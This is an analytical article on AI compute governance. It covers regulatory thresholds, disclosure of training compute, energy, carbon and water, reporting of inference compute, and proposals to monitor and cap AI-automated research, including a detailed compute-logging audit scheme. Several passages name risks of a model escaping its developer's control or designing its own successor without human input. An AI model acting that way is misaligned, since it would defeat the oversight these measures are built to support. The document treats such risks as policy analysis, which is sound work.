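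Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do well or badly on the tests. But the developer also cannot run the tests itself, so it can find out how its model performs on them only if officials share their assessments. Outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it evenly. The trigger covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not meet it.

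The order also does not solve the problem of choosing which models to test. Participation is voluntary, so developers decide which models to submit, and a careless developer may submit none. With a compute threshold, the government could at least identify the large models it had not seen.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that the administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. The order gives officials no power to do this. If ARI is right, the government must be relying on informal pressure or another legal authority, and developers face a capability threshold they cannot see or formally contest.

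### Company size

Another approach is to regulate developers instead of individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers, regardless of the model or its use. Ball later joined the White House science office.

Regulating companies by size suits duties that do not belong to a single model. A company protects all its models from theft with the same security staff, and its researchers may use several unreleased models at once. If the company is covered, nobody has to decide whether an update counts as a new model before applying the rules. Regulators would not need a FLOP count to determine which companies are covered, though the law could still require those companies to report one.

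Ball's earlier essay, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, explains why company size may be harder to manipulate than compute. Compute costs money, so developers want to use less of it even without regulation, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Companies, however, generally want to grow. American banking law imposes stricter rules on larger banks, and although economists have found many bad incentives in it, few firms try to stay small to avoid those rules.

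The argument is only partly convincing. Developers have long had a reason to save compute, yet the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year because companies used their savings to train better models. But Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP, which is closer to what Ball expected. A company can also stay below a size threshold without shrinking, for instance by moving its AI work into a subsidiary, unless the law counts the whole group.

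Ball thought that compute should not trigger regulation of models. But he thought governments could keep requiring developers to report it at frontier levels, to give policymakers some peace of mind.

The measure of company size a law uses affects which companies it covers. Revenue is easy to find in a company's accounts, but a developer can spend billions on research before it sells anything. A test based on total revenue would also cover large retailers and banks that are only trying out AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by head count. Bommasani and colleagues therefore warn against ordinary measures of company size. Spending on AI research avoids most of these problems, though a law would have to define which salaries, chips and experiments count.

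A company-size threshold would still miss a small firm with a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues point to DeepSeek, which produced highly influential models as a relatively small company. Anthropic proposes $1 billion a year in AI research spending as one of its triggers. That is more than 20 times the top of the rough range given earlier for DeepSeek's research computing, although salaries and other costs would narrow the gap. But compute thresholds would have missed DeepSeek's V3 too, since training it took only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the European and the American thresholds.

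### Number of users

A model with a hundred million users can spread errors and biases much further than one with a thousand. Cohere suggests estimating how many people a model may affect. The EU's AI Act lists having at least 10,000 registered business users as one criterion for designating models.

User numbers are a poor guide to the risk of catastrophic misuse, because one user may be enough to cause a catastrophe. They can also be hard to obtain. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run a copy, and the developer may not know how many people do.

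Internal use is an even larger gap, because a model that a company keeps for its own researchers has no customers, however much work it does. The roughly 30,000 AI agents at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026 would add no one to a count of outside users. A rule based on reach would not cover such a model, even if it escaped its developer's control or helped to build a more dangerous successor.

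### Combining triggers

A rule covers fewer companies if it joins its triggers with "and" than if it joins them with "or". SB 1047 required both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs. Anthropic's June framework requires more than 10^25 FLOP and either large AI revenue or large research spending. Each condition added with "and" spares some companies that probably pose little risk, but it also makes it easier for a small company with an efficient and dangerous model to escape the rule.

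The EU uses "or", since the Commission can add models below the compute threshold to the strictest category. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that the Act's scientific panel can alert the Commission to a risky model that does not meet the numerical thresholds. This addresses Newsom's worry about small models, but a developer whose model is below 10^25 FLOP cannot be sure that the rules will not apply to it later.

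A law can also give each trigger its own duties. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Utah's HB 286 would have applied to developers of models above 10^26 operations but reserved its strictest requirements for those with annual revenue of $500 million or more. These companies would have had to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. This follows the California experts' advice fairly closely, because the number of users matters more for protecting children than the number of operations. The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House objected.

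Anthropic's draft federal bill uses separate tests for which companies it covers and when the government can block a model. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. Outside evaluators would regularly review each covered developer and its models, and would have to report an imminent risk of this kind to the department within 72 hours.

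## Whether compute figures should be public

A regulator can apply a compute threshold without anyone else seeing the figures, so people who want developers to publish them want them for other purposes. Researchers want to know how much of AI's progress comes from larger training runs. Customers and citizens want to test companies' claims about their models, and environmental analysts want to estimate how much electricity and water AI uses. Developers reply that publishing the figures would help their competitors.

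### What developers publish now

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models has run the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models, using 100 yes-or-no questions. Seven companies wrote their own answers, and the researchers searched public documents for the other six. Two researchers scored each answer separately, agreeing 89 per cent of the time, and the companies could then dispute their scores.

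Nine of the questions concern compute. A company earns a point for disclosing each of these:

- the compute used in the final training run
- the compute used to build the model, including experiments
- the training time, in days and in chip-hours
- the number and type of chips
- the compute provider, meaning whoever owns the hardware
- the energy used in the final run
- the resulting carbon emissions
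- the water used
- how the company divides its compute among its teams

For the first two, the company has to give the total to at least one significant figure and explain how it measured or estimated the figure.

| Company | Compute points, out of 9 | What earned the points |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 9 | All nine items |
| DeepSeek | 4 | Provider, chips, training time, division among teams |
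| AI21 Labs | 2 | Provider, chips |
| Meta | 2 | Provider, carbon emissions |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 1 | Provider |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0 | None |

Nine of the 13 companies named their compute provider, which was easy for the seven that own their hardware. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute for the final training run. IBM's Granite 3.0 8B took 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP and Writer's Palmyra X5 took 1.2 × 10^24, both small by frontier standards. Llama 3.1 405B took more than 30 times as much as Palmyra X5. Wan and colleagues point out that developers disclose least about the models that outsiders believe took the most compute.

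The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the Index, because the researchers replaced more than half of the questions, made others stricter and assessed a different set of companies. But some companies also disclosed less. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave its training compute as 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider. Neither company gave the same information for its 2025 flagship model.

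*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026) examines the same problem from one release to the next. It applies 24 of the Index's questions, four of them about compute, to the pre-training of 41 language models or groups of models from 17 families. The developers published the parameters of all 41, and for 14 they also provided training code and data or enough information to reproduce the work. ChatGPT made a first pass through the documents, and both authors then checked every score.

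The study compares 24 releases with their predecessors. Scores fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. On the compute questions, Islam and Zaman counted ten losses and six gains. DeepSeek scored 6 points for each of its first three releases in the study, but 3 for the latest, V4-Flash. OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, matched its predecessor's total of 17 but lost the points for final-run compute and provider. A lost point means the newer model's documents do not meet the criterion, and Islam and Zaman do not claim that developers withdrew information or hid it on purpose. The sample may overstate disclosure across the field, because it generally includes only releases with a technical report.

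Only two of the 41 entries met the criterion for final-run compute. Llama 3.1 did not meet it because Meta published a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP without explaining how it calculated the figure. The criterion makes open models look less transparent than they are. Anyone can work out an open model's size from its published parameters, and 37 of the 41 entries disclosed the amount of training data. Those two numbers are enough to estimate compute with the architecture method.

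Most developers of closed models disclose neither the number of parameters nor the amount of training data. In the Index, five companies disclosed how much data they trained on, and four of them also publish their models' parameters. The public debate about secrecy therefore mainly concerns closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### What outsiders can do with the figures

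Epoch AI's estimates of how much MiniMax and Z.ai spent on final training runs depended on compute figures as well as the companies' accounts. Epoch AI converted FLOP estimates for the companies' models into dollars and compared them with each company's compute spending a quarter before the models' release, because developers pay for the research behind a model months in advance.

Forecasters also need compute figures to tell how much of the gains come from larger runs and how much from better methods, because a company that lacks the chips or money for larger runs can still find better methods.

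Disclosure can help customers interpret advertised training costs, as the case of Palmyra X5 shows. Amazon's April 2025 announcement, *Writer releases new adaptive reasoning LLM Palmyra X5 with 1M context window*, says that Writer trained the model "for just $1 million in GPUs". Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, which contains Writer's answers to the Index, gives 340,000 GPU-hours for the final run. At $2 an hour, that comes to $680,000, so the advertised figure is plausible for the final run. But Writer also told the Index that the model had cost $7 million to $8 million, including about $6 million for compute. A customer who took $1 million to be the cost of developing the model would be wrong by a factor of at least seven.

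Writer's other figures are harder to reconcile. Writer calculated its total of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP with the architecture method, using 50 billion active parameters and 4 trillion tokens. Performing that many operations in 340,000 chip-hours would require every chip to be an H100 running at 99 per cent of its 16-bit peak, but developers usually achieve 20 to 60 per cent. Training in an 8-bit format would halve the required utilisation, but Writer says in one answer that some of the chips were A100s, which have less than a third of the H100's 16-bit speed. At least one of the inputs is probably wrong.

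IBM's compute total is more credible. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM multiplied 832,102 GPU-hours by a measured 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP per GPU-hour. The architecture method gives nearly the same total, about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP for 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens. The training time is less convincing. IBM says the run took 120 days on 768 chips, but that many chips would complete 832,102 GPU-hours in 45 days. The chips may have been idle or doing other work for the rest of the time.

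The Index gave both companies full marks for compute because it scores disclosure and does not test accuracy. Outsiders can find these inconsistencies only because each company published several related numbers that can be compared, not just a FLOP total.

### From chip-hours to electricity

Estimating the electricity for a training run starts with the number of chip-hours and the power each chip draws. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s, which have a maximum power of 700 watts:

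30.84 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, or 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

This estimate covers only the chips, not the cooling or the processors, memory and network equipment around them, and it assumes that the chips drew full power throughout. To allow for cooling and other losses in the building, analysts multiply by the data centre's power usage effectiveness, which is the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. IBM used 1.3 for its own cluster. At that ratio, Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 28 GWh.

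A FLOP total is a much weaker starting point for estimating energy use, because the energy per operation depends on the chip and how well the developer uses it. The Index's organisers gave companies an example calculation that assumes 3.74 × 10^21 FLOP per megawatt-hour. That matches an A100 running at its full 16-bit speed on 300 watts, which no real training run achieves. At that rate, Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 10 GWh. IBM reports 757 megawatt-hours for Granite 3.0 8B, including cooling, or about 7.5 × 10^20 FLOP per megawatt-hour. At IBM's rate, Llama's total would take 51 GWh. A law meant to inform the public about energy should therefore require either chip-hours and chip type or metered electricity, in addition to FLOP.

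The final training run also accounts for only part of the compute used to develop a model. *A Full Accounting of Models’ GPU Use*, a newsletter article about research by Jacob Morrison, Noah A. Smith and Emma Strubell, reports that development took 82 per cent of the GPU-hours used for one family of open models. IBM counted 7.7 million GPU-hours for the whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, which is about nine times the total for the final run of the 8-billion-parameter model. Under the same assumptions about power and cooling, the family would have used about 7 GWh.

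A compute figure for the base model alone leaves out the computing that other people do when they build on it. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) argues that cheaper training can raise total energy use because more people then train their own versions, and that developers rarely report the energy or water used for these versions in a comparable way. It proposes attaching standard carbon and water records to each model, so that analysts can add up the footprint of a model and all the versions derived from it.

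### Emissions and water

The amount of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour depends on where the electricity comes from. IBM and Writer both assumed 0.39 kilograms, the United States average, which gives 295 tonnes for Granite 3.0 8B. IBM trained the model on a single cluster, whose local grid could have been considerably cleaner or dirtier than the national average.

Meta publishes two emissions totals for Llama 4, its 2025 flagship. Wan and colleagues report that the location-based total is 1,999 tonnes and the market-based total is zero. A location-based total uses the average emissions of the grids that supplied the electricity. A market-based total accounts for the electricity a company has contracted to buy, and Meta says it has matched all its electricity use with clean and renewable energy.

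Training Llama 4 took 7.38 million H100-hours. At 700 watts per GPU, that is about 5.2 GWh, so the location-based emissions total is equivalent to 0.39 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, very close to the US average. At the same rate, Llama 3.1 405B would come to about 8,400 tonnes. Its market-based total would be zero if Meta's purchases covered that run too. The location-based total is more useful for comparing training runs because it rises with the electricity used. The market-based total mainly reflects how Meta buys power, and would still be zero if the next model used ten times as much electricity.

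Water estimates vary even more. IBM measured 2.83 litres per kilowatt-hour at its data centre in April 2025. The Index's example answer uses 1.8 litres, a 2021 estimate for US data centres, and Writer took 0.2 litres from published research, describing the result as a lower bound. Applied to 28 GWh for Llama 3.1 405B, the highest rate gives 79 million litres and the lowest 5.6 million. Part of that gap reflects real differences in climate and cooling systems, and the rest comes from what each analyst decides to count.

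Ten of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed none of the energy, carbon or water figures. Google explained that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impact. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) also reports that no existing standard covers all the dimensions of that impact, including hardware manufacturing. But IBM and Writer published their assumptions along with their results, so readers can replace any assumption they doubt. Google could do the same without waiting for a standard.

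### Figures for a single prompt

Some developers publish an average footprint for one exchange with a user. The French developer Mistral did so in a study carried out with the French ecological transition agency and reviewed by two consultancies. According to a blog summary by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, a 400-token reply from Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, produces 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and uses 45 millilitres of water.

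Mistral's figure for a reply is marginal, so it excludes any share of the training, and it also leaves out the user's phone or computer. It applies to one length of reply, whereas a reasoning model may write many times more text before it answers. The energy used is hard to work out from the emissions because it depends on the grid. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity at the US average, a reply would take about 3 watt-hours, but on a grid that emits a tenth as much per watt-hour, it would take about 30.

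Mistral's study also gives a larger total for Large 2: 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281 million litres of water by January 2025. According to the summary, this is the footprint of training, but it includes 18 months of use. The emissions equal those of about 18 billion 400-token replies. Without knowing how many replies the model generated, readers cannot tell whether training or use caused more of the total. Wan and colleagues make the same criticism of per-prompt figures in general, since no company in the Index publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Mistral still scored zero for compute in the Index because the assessment covered a different model, Medium 3.

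### Why developers withhold the figures

Google gave the Index the most detailed defence of secrecy. It supports the Frontier Model Forum's method for measuring compute but will not publish the results, because they "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". It is concerned about what a FLOP total could reveal when combined with other information, such as a model's architecture and a summary of its training data. Anthropic gave a shorter defence for 27 of the 100 questions, saying that the information is proprietary and that secrecy protects its competitive advantages and intellectual property.

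A competitor could use a published compute figure to estimate a model's size. Suppose a developer reports 3 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, and a rival has good reason to believe the developer used 15 trillion tokens. Under the usual formula, dividing the compute by six times the number of tokens gives about 330 billion active parameters. The rival can then estimate what the developer pays to run the model and how far the developer could cut its prices.

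A compute total can also reveal efficiency. If two models perform equally well and one used a third of the compute, the developer of the other learns that there is a more efficient method that may be worth looking for. DeepSeek's published figures for V3 had this effect on many developers. Separate totals for pre-training and reinforcement learning would show which kind of training a company is prioritizing.

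This argument is strongest for closed frontier models, whose size and training data competitors do not already know, and weak for models with published parameters. It also does not explain why OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider, because competitors would learn little about how to train a model from the name of a cloud company. Google adds in its answer that attackers could use the numbers for reverse engineering, but doesn't explain how.

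Competitors can estimate compute figures without official announcements. Epoch AI estimated the hardware behind GPT-4.5 partly from satellite images, and a rival developer can also compare with its own training runs. When a company keeps its figures secret, other AI companies can therefore probably estimate them more accurately than the public can. But official figures would be more precise than these estimates, and the extra precision could be valuable to a company trying to copy a competitor's methods.

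IBM was willing to answer every compute question, but other developers could have more to lose from disclosure. IBM's customers are businesses that want to know how suppliers build their models, and its 8-billion-parameter model has few secrets of value to a frontier developer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is closer to the frontier, but Meta also published that model's parameters, so the compute total revealed little more.

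### Confidential filing, ranges and delay

Confidential filing, as in the EU, protects trade secrets well as long as the authority keeps its files secure, but it does not directly help researchers or customers. An authority could publish industry totals from the figures it receives, such as the combined training compute of all models above a threshold or the electricity used to train them. If a total covered only a few companies, though, each could subtract its own figure and learn something about the others.

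Publishing a range gives the public some information about each model, but the range has to be wide to protect the developer. A total of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, rounded to the one significant figure that the Index requires, could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5 × 10^25. In the example with 15 trillion tokens, the rival could still work out the number of active parameters to within about 17 per cent. If the developer said only that the total lay between 10^25 and 10^26, the model could have anywhere from 110 billion to 1.1 trillion active parameters.

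A tenfold range also hides a lot of detail from researchers. At the historical growth rate, the compute used in the largest training runs grows tenfold in about 20 months, so two generations of models could fall within the same range. A range this wide is more useful for correcting a large mistake, as Sam McCandlish did for Anthropic's 2026 models without giving competitors the total for any one model.

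A published energy total reveals roughly how much compute was used, even if the company doesn't intend it to. A reader who knows the type of chip can convert the energy into chip-hours, then estimate the compute to within a factor of about three, since utilisation usually lies between 20 and 60 per cent. A developer that wants to hide its FLOP total therefore has a reason to hide its energy use as well. Reporting one annual energy total for the whole company would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't show how much energy any single model used.

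Developers could publish exact compute figures after a delay, which would make the figures less useful to competitors. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a figure published a year late describes a run about a quarter the size of the newest ones. The delay would matter little to researchers studying long-term trends, but it would matter more to customers, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. Some efficiency secrets could also still be worth protecting after a year.

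A delay in publication also needs a fixed end, because when a company can choose the date, outsiders cannot tell a delay from a refusal. According to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

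The EU's voluntary code of practice encourages companies to consider publishing some or all of the documentation they keep for the authorities, which includes training compute, but it sets no deadline. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Transparency Index, helped write the code. Wan and colleagues, including Bommasani, suggest that companies may publish more to stay on good terms with the EU's AI Office. They finished the 2025 edition of the index too soon after the code appeared to test this. They expected the clearest improvement in disclosure about training data, for which the AI Act requires a public summary.

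## Whether developers should report operating compute

Developers may run a model for years after training it. Proposals to make them report the computing power used to run models have multiplied in 2026, for two reasons. First, many models now perform better when they use more computation on each answer, so regulators can learn less from the training total about what a released model can do. Second, AI companies have started using their own models to do research, and some governments and researchers fear that this could speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to manage it.

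People worried about released models want to know how much compute goes into inference, while those worried about automated research would learn more from how a company divides its chips among research, customers and safety.

### When running a model overtakes training it

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training takes:

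6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Running the model takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. If the model processes a trillion tokens a day for customers, the daily total is:

2 × (100 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

Training a model takes three times as many operations per token as serving it, so operating compute equals training compute once the model has served three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens that serves 1 trillion a day reaches that point after 60 days, and after a year its operating compute is about six times its training compute. The size of the model doesn't affect these results, because the number of parameters appears in both formulas.

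A trillion tokens a day is modest for a leading company. In *The Compute Crunch*, Ojha puts traffic through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, at about 15 billion tokens a minute, or 22 trillion a day. If the model in the example handled all of that traffic, the total compute used to run it would exceed the compute used to train it in less than three days. This is only a rough check on scale, because several models of different sizes share OpenAI's traffic.

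The date when operating compute overtakes training compute also depends on the unit. Chips often do less arithmetic per hour when they generate text than when they train. If utilisation is 40 per cent in training and 10 per cent in serving, each arithmetic operation takes four times as much chip time in serving, and operating compute overtakes training compute after 15 days when measured in GPU-hours. A law that required both figures would have to specify the unit, or companies could choose the one that suited them.

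### What longer reasoning adds

A reasoning model generates intermediate steps before it answers. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model can build on earlier results, correct mistakes and try different approaches. For the model in the example, a 500-token answer takes about 10^14 FLOP, and an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10^16 FLOP.

A user can also run the same model many times on one problem. If the model has a 5 per cent chance of solving the problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 per cent. This helps most when something can pick out the right answer, such as a program that tests code. Without such a check, the user has to find the correct answers, about five, among the 100. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat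 its mistakes.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that these methods undermine rules based on training compute. In his illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. The second model would be far below both the European and the American thresholds. He gives no measurements to support these figures, and the trade-off between training and operating compute must vary a great deal between tasks.

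Ansari also points to agents, which combine a model with software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in loops. Some of an agent's ability comes from that software, which anyone can improve without training the model further.

### Many users or intensive use

If developers also reported their total inference compute, the figure wouldn't show whether many people were using a model lightly or a few were using it intensively. The trillion tokens a day in the example, which take 2 × 10^23 FLOP, could be a billion replies of 1,000 tokens each or 10,000 research tasks of 100 million tokens each. Those tasks might include a serious attempt to break into a bank.

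Agents make this ambiguity worse. Westenberg, in *Is Compute the New Oil?*, writes that an agent often uses more compute on a single prompt than hundreds of chatbot prompts did in 2023. Ojha estimates that agents multiply the compute a given user needs by 10 to 100. These are commentators' rough figures, but they suggest that a developer's total operating compute could rise tenfold without any new customers.

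A regulator worried about dangerous uses would learn less from total operating compute than from how it is distributed, including how many tokens the largest tasks consume, how many customers run such tasks, and how much of the work is internal. The total is more useful for planning electricity supply or comparing how fast companies are growing.

It is also unclear who would report. The company that trains a model may not be the one that runs it, as Ansari points out, especially when the model is open. Cloud companies could report what runs on their chips, but an obligation designed for a few customers with month-long training runs would be hard to apply to millions of short requests. It also would not cover people who run a small model on a laptop.

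### What existing rules ask about inference

Ansari claims that existing threshold rules all tie their duties to training compute and that "none attaches an obligation to inference". He bases this on three instruments: the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked 2023 order, and the United Kingdom's non-statutory code for frontier AI.

He is right that running a model a great deal does not bring a developer under the AI Act's strictest rules. The same is true of the laws in California and New York, which his comparison leaves out.

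The claim is too strong if it means that the rules don't cover inference at all. The documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice includes an entry for the "benchmarked amount of computation used for inference", in FLOP, along with the task and hardware used to measure it. The form treats this as part of the energy information that the Act requires. The energy used in inference depends partly on equipment the provider may not control, so the provider reports computation instead, which depends mainly on the model.

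A provider could, for example, report the computation needed to generate 100,000 tokens, which for the 100-billion-parameter model would be about 2 × 10^16 FLOP. An official could then see how much computation the model needs for a given amount of output, but not how much the model is used, because the form doesn't include the number of tokens served. The item applies to general-purpose models on either side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

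California's law addresses the running of models by requiring large developers to file summaries of the risks from internal use. According to National Law Review, these are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets in writing. A company could file a thorough summary without saying what share of its chips its internal models used.

Europe has a figure for the compute used per unit of inference, and California has a duty concerning internal use, but neither requires developers to report their total operating compute.

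### How a developer divides its compute

A compute figure for a released model usually covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that these runs took about 7 per cent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and that running models for users took 26 per cent. The remaining two-thirds went on research that didn't directly produce a released model.

Such a breakdown can go out of date quickly. Epoch AI later estimated $4 billion for inference from August to December 2025, a rate of about $9.6 billion a year and more than five times the $1.8 billion of 2024. The 2024 estimate also can't show how much research OpenAI's models did, because it groups experiments run by people and by AI systems together.

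In the RAND Corporation paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on the share of their research that AI companies have automated or the amount of compute they give to experiments directed by AI. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems contributing to their own improvement. No developer has disclosed its strongest form, in which a system would design its own successor.

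Voluntary figures are hard to interpret, as Anthropic's disclosure of September 2026 illustrates. The 6 per cent for safety that Business Today reported was a share of R&D compute. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported that between 6 and 12 per cent of the company's computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the task. These percentages are shares of different totals, and monitoring users for misuse is different work from safety research.

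The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, wants AI companies to publish information about the automation of their research, and wants Congress to require them to disclose how they manage the risks. Fist, Khan and colleagues explain the institute's reasoning in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the harm, so they favour measures with few downsides if the danger never appears. If automated research did cross a dangerous threshold, they would encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest work.

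Other proposals would go further. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a hard cap on the total compute a company can use for internal R&D. Any of these plans would need a record of how the chips were used.

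### California's recommendations

California took up the idea on 18 November 2026, when Governor Newsom released recommendations for strengthening the state's AI law. The Government Operations Agency wrote them in consultation with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. The Governor of California's official announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), includes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, defined as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor without human input.

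Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, says companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AIs doing AI research. He says the state could then cap that fraction if it judged the risk unacceptable. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the reporting duty as covering how much computing developers use to automate AI development.

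Lawmakers would need to decide whether to cap the fraction or the amount of compute a company uses for automated research. Under a 10 per cent cap, a company already at the limit could double the compute it uses for that research by doubling its total. A cap on the amount would prevent this, but it would need frequent revision as chips improved.

The reporting period matters too. A company could devote 60 per cent of its compute to automated research for two weeks and 5 per cent for the other eleven weeks of a quarter. A quarterly report would show the average, about 13 per cent, but not the two-week increase.

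The hardest part of drafting the law is defining what counts as AI doing AI research. Suppose an agent based on the 100-billion-parameter model processes 10 million tokens in a day, which takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP. It then launches a training experiment that takes 10^21 FLOP, 500 times as much. If the law counts only the agent's own inference, the reported share will be tiny. If it counts every experiment an agent starts, a company could avoid reporting an experiment by having an employee start it. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel their work to get around a weak definition.

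None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions, Becerra promises standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority. He doesn't mention the cap, though he says he will "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to". In the same collection, AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, says the state's licensed evaluators should give first priority to monitoring steps toward recursive self-improvement.

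Wiblin expects legal challenges based on free speech and on the claim that California is regulating beyond its borders. He notes that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect only in January 2028. Lawmakers could make it take effect sooner by passing it as an urgent measure with a two-thirds vote, or by passing it in a special session called by the governor.

### Dean and Larsen's scheme

On 17 November, the day before California's announcement, Dean and Larsen published their more detailed scheme for verifying a slowdown. It counts GPU-hours rather than FLOP, so it also covers idle chips.

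The company would start by logging everything it runs. Each entry records the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or access key responsible. The rest of the entry depends on the kind of work:

- Research entries include the code and datasets. They also link to any jobs and agents the work started, and to the agent that started it, if there was one.
- Inference entries, for customers or staff, name the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output feeds into training. They include the transcript unless the user has an agreement that the company will not keep it.
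- Monitoring entries link to the work the monitor was checking.

The links between entries would help with California's problem of definition. If an agent launched 20 training experiments, an auditor could follow the links and count the compute used for the agent's inference, the experiments, or both.

The company would then convert its chips to a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent. By 16-bit peak speed, an A100-hour is worth about 0.32 H100-hours. But the speed of generating text often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, and by that measure the larger version of the A100 is worth about 0.6 of an H100. Suppose a company does its research on 100,000 H100s and serves its customers with 100,000 of those A100s. Serving customers accounts for 50 per cent of its raw GPU-hours, 24 per cent of its compute by peak speed and 38 per cent by memory speed. The company could raise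 or lower its reported research share by choosing a different conversion rate, so Dean and Larsen want it to publish the rates.

Next, the company would sort the work into categories, using AI classifiers and human reviewers. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented developer that is not slowing down:

| Category | What it includes | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | Experiments on algorithms and data, data generation, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports these | 64% |
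| Serving customers | Inference for outside users | 19% |
| Customer inference used for training | Conversations or other output that the company trains on, directly or after rewriting | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Models that check for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | Spare chips, downtime and new machines not yet in use | 7% |

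Adding the customer inference that feeds training brings the capabilities total to 66 per cent. In the second example, a developer that has slowed down uses 20 per cent of its compute for capabilities R&D and 51 per cent for serving customers. These numbers illustrate a possible disclosure and are not estimates for any real company.

Dean and Larsen suggest a public disclosure every two weeks, which would reveal short bursts of compute use that a quarterly average hides. Each disclosure would include a random sample of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be selected. They would first make the disclosure part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then move it to a channel with real liability, such as a company's financial reports.

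The proposal's designers concede that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but claim that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if a company had strong reasons to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a developer that reported using 20 per cent for capabilities might be using 26. Auditors could still distinguish that developer from one using 66 per cent, but could not enforce a cap to the nearest percentage point. The 6 per cent figure is the designers' claim about a proposal, so it deserves less confidence than an error rate from real audits.

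### Disputed categories and mixed workloads

The division between capabilities research and everything else is the weakest part of the scheme. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely and that there are many edge cases. They therefore make the category broad, including any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute that falls outside the category.

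That definition protects against relabelling, but it can misrepresent a careful company. Research on making models follow instructions reliably may make them both safer and more useful, and all of it would count as capabilities work. A company that did a lot of this research would look much like one that did none. Under this definition, Anthropic's safety share could fall even if its researchers' work didn't change.

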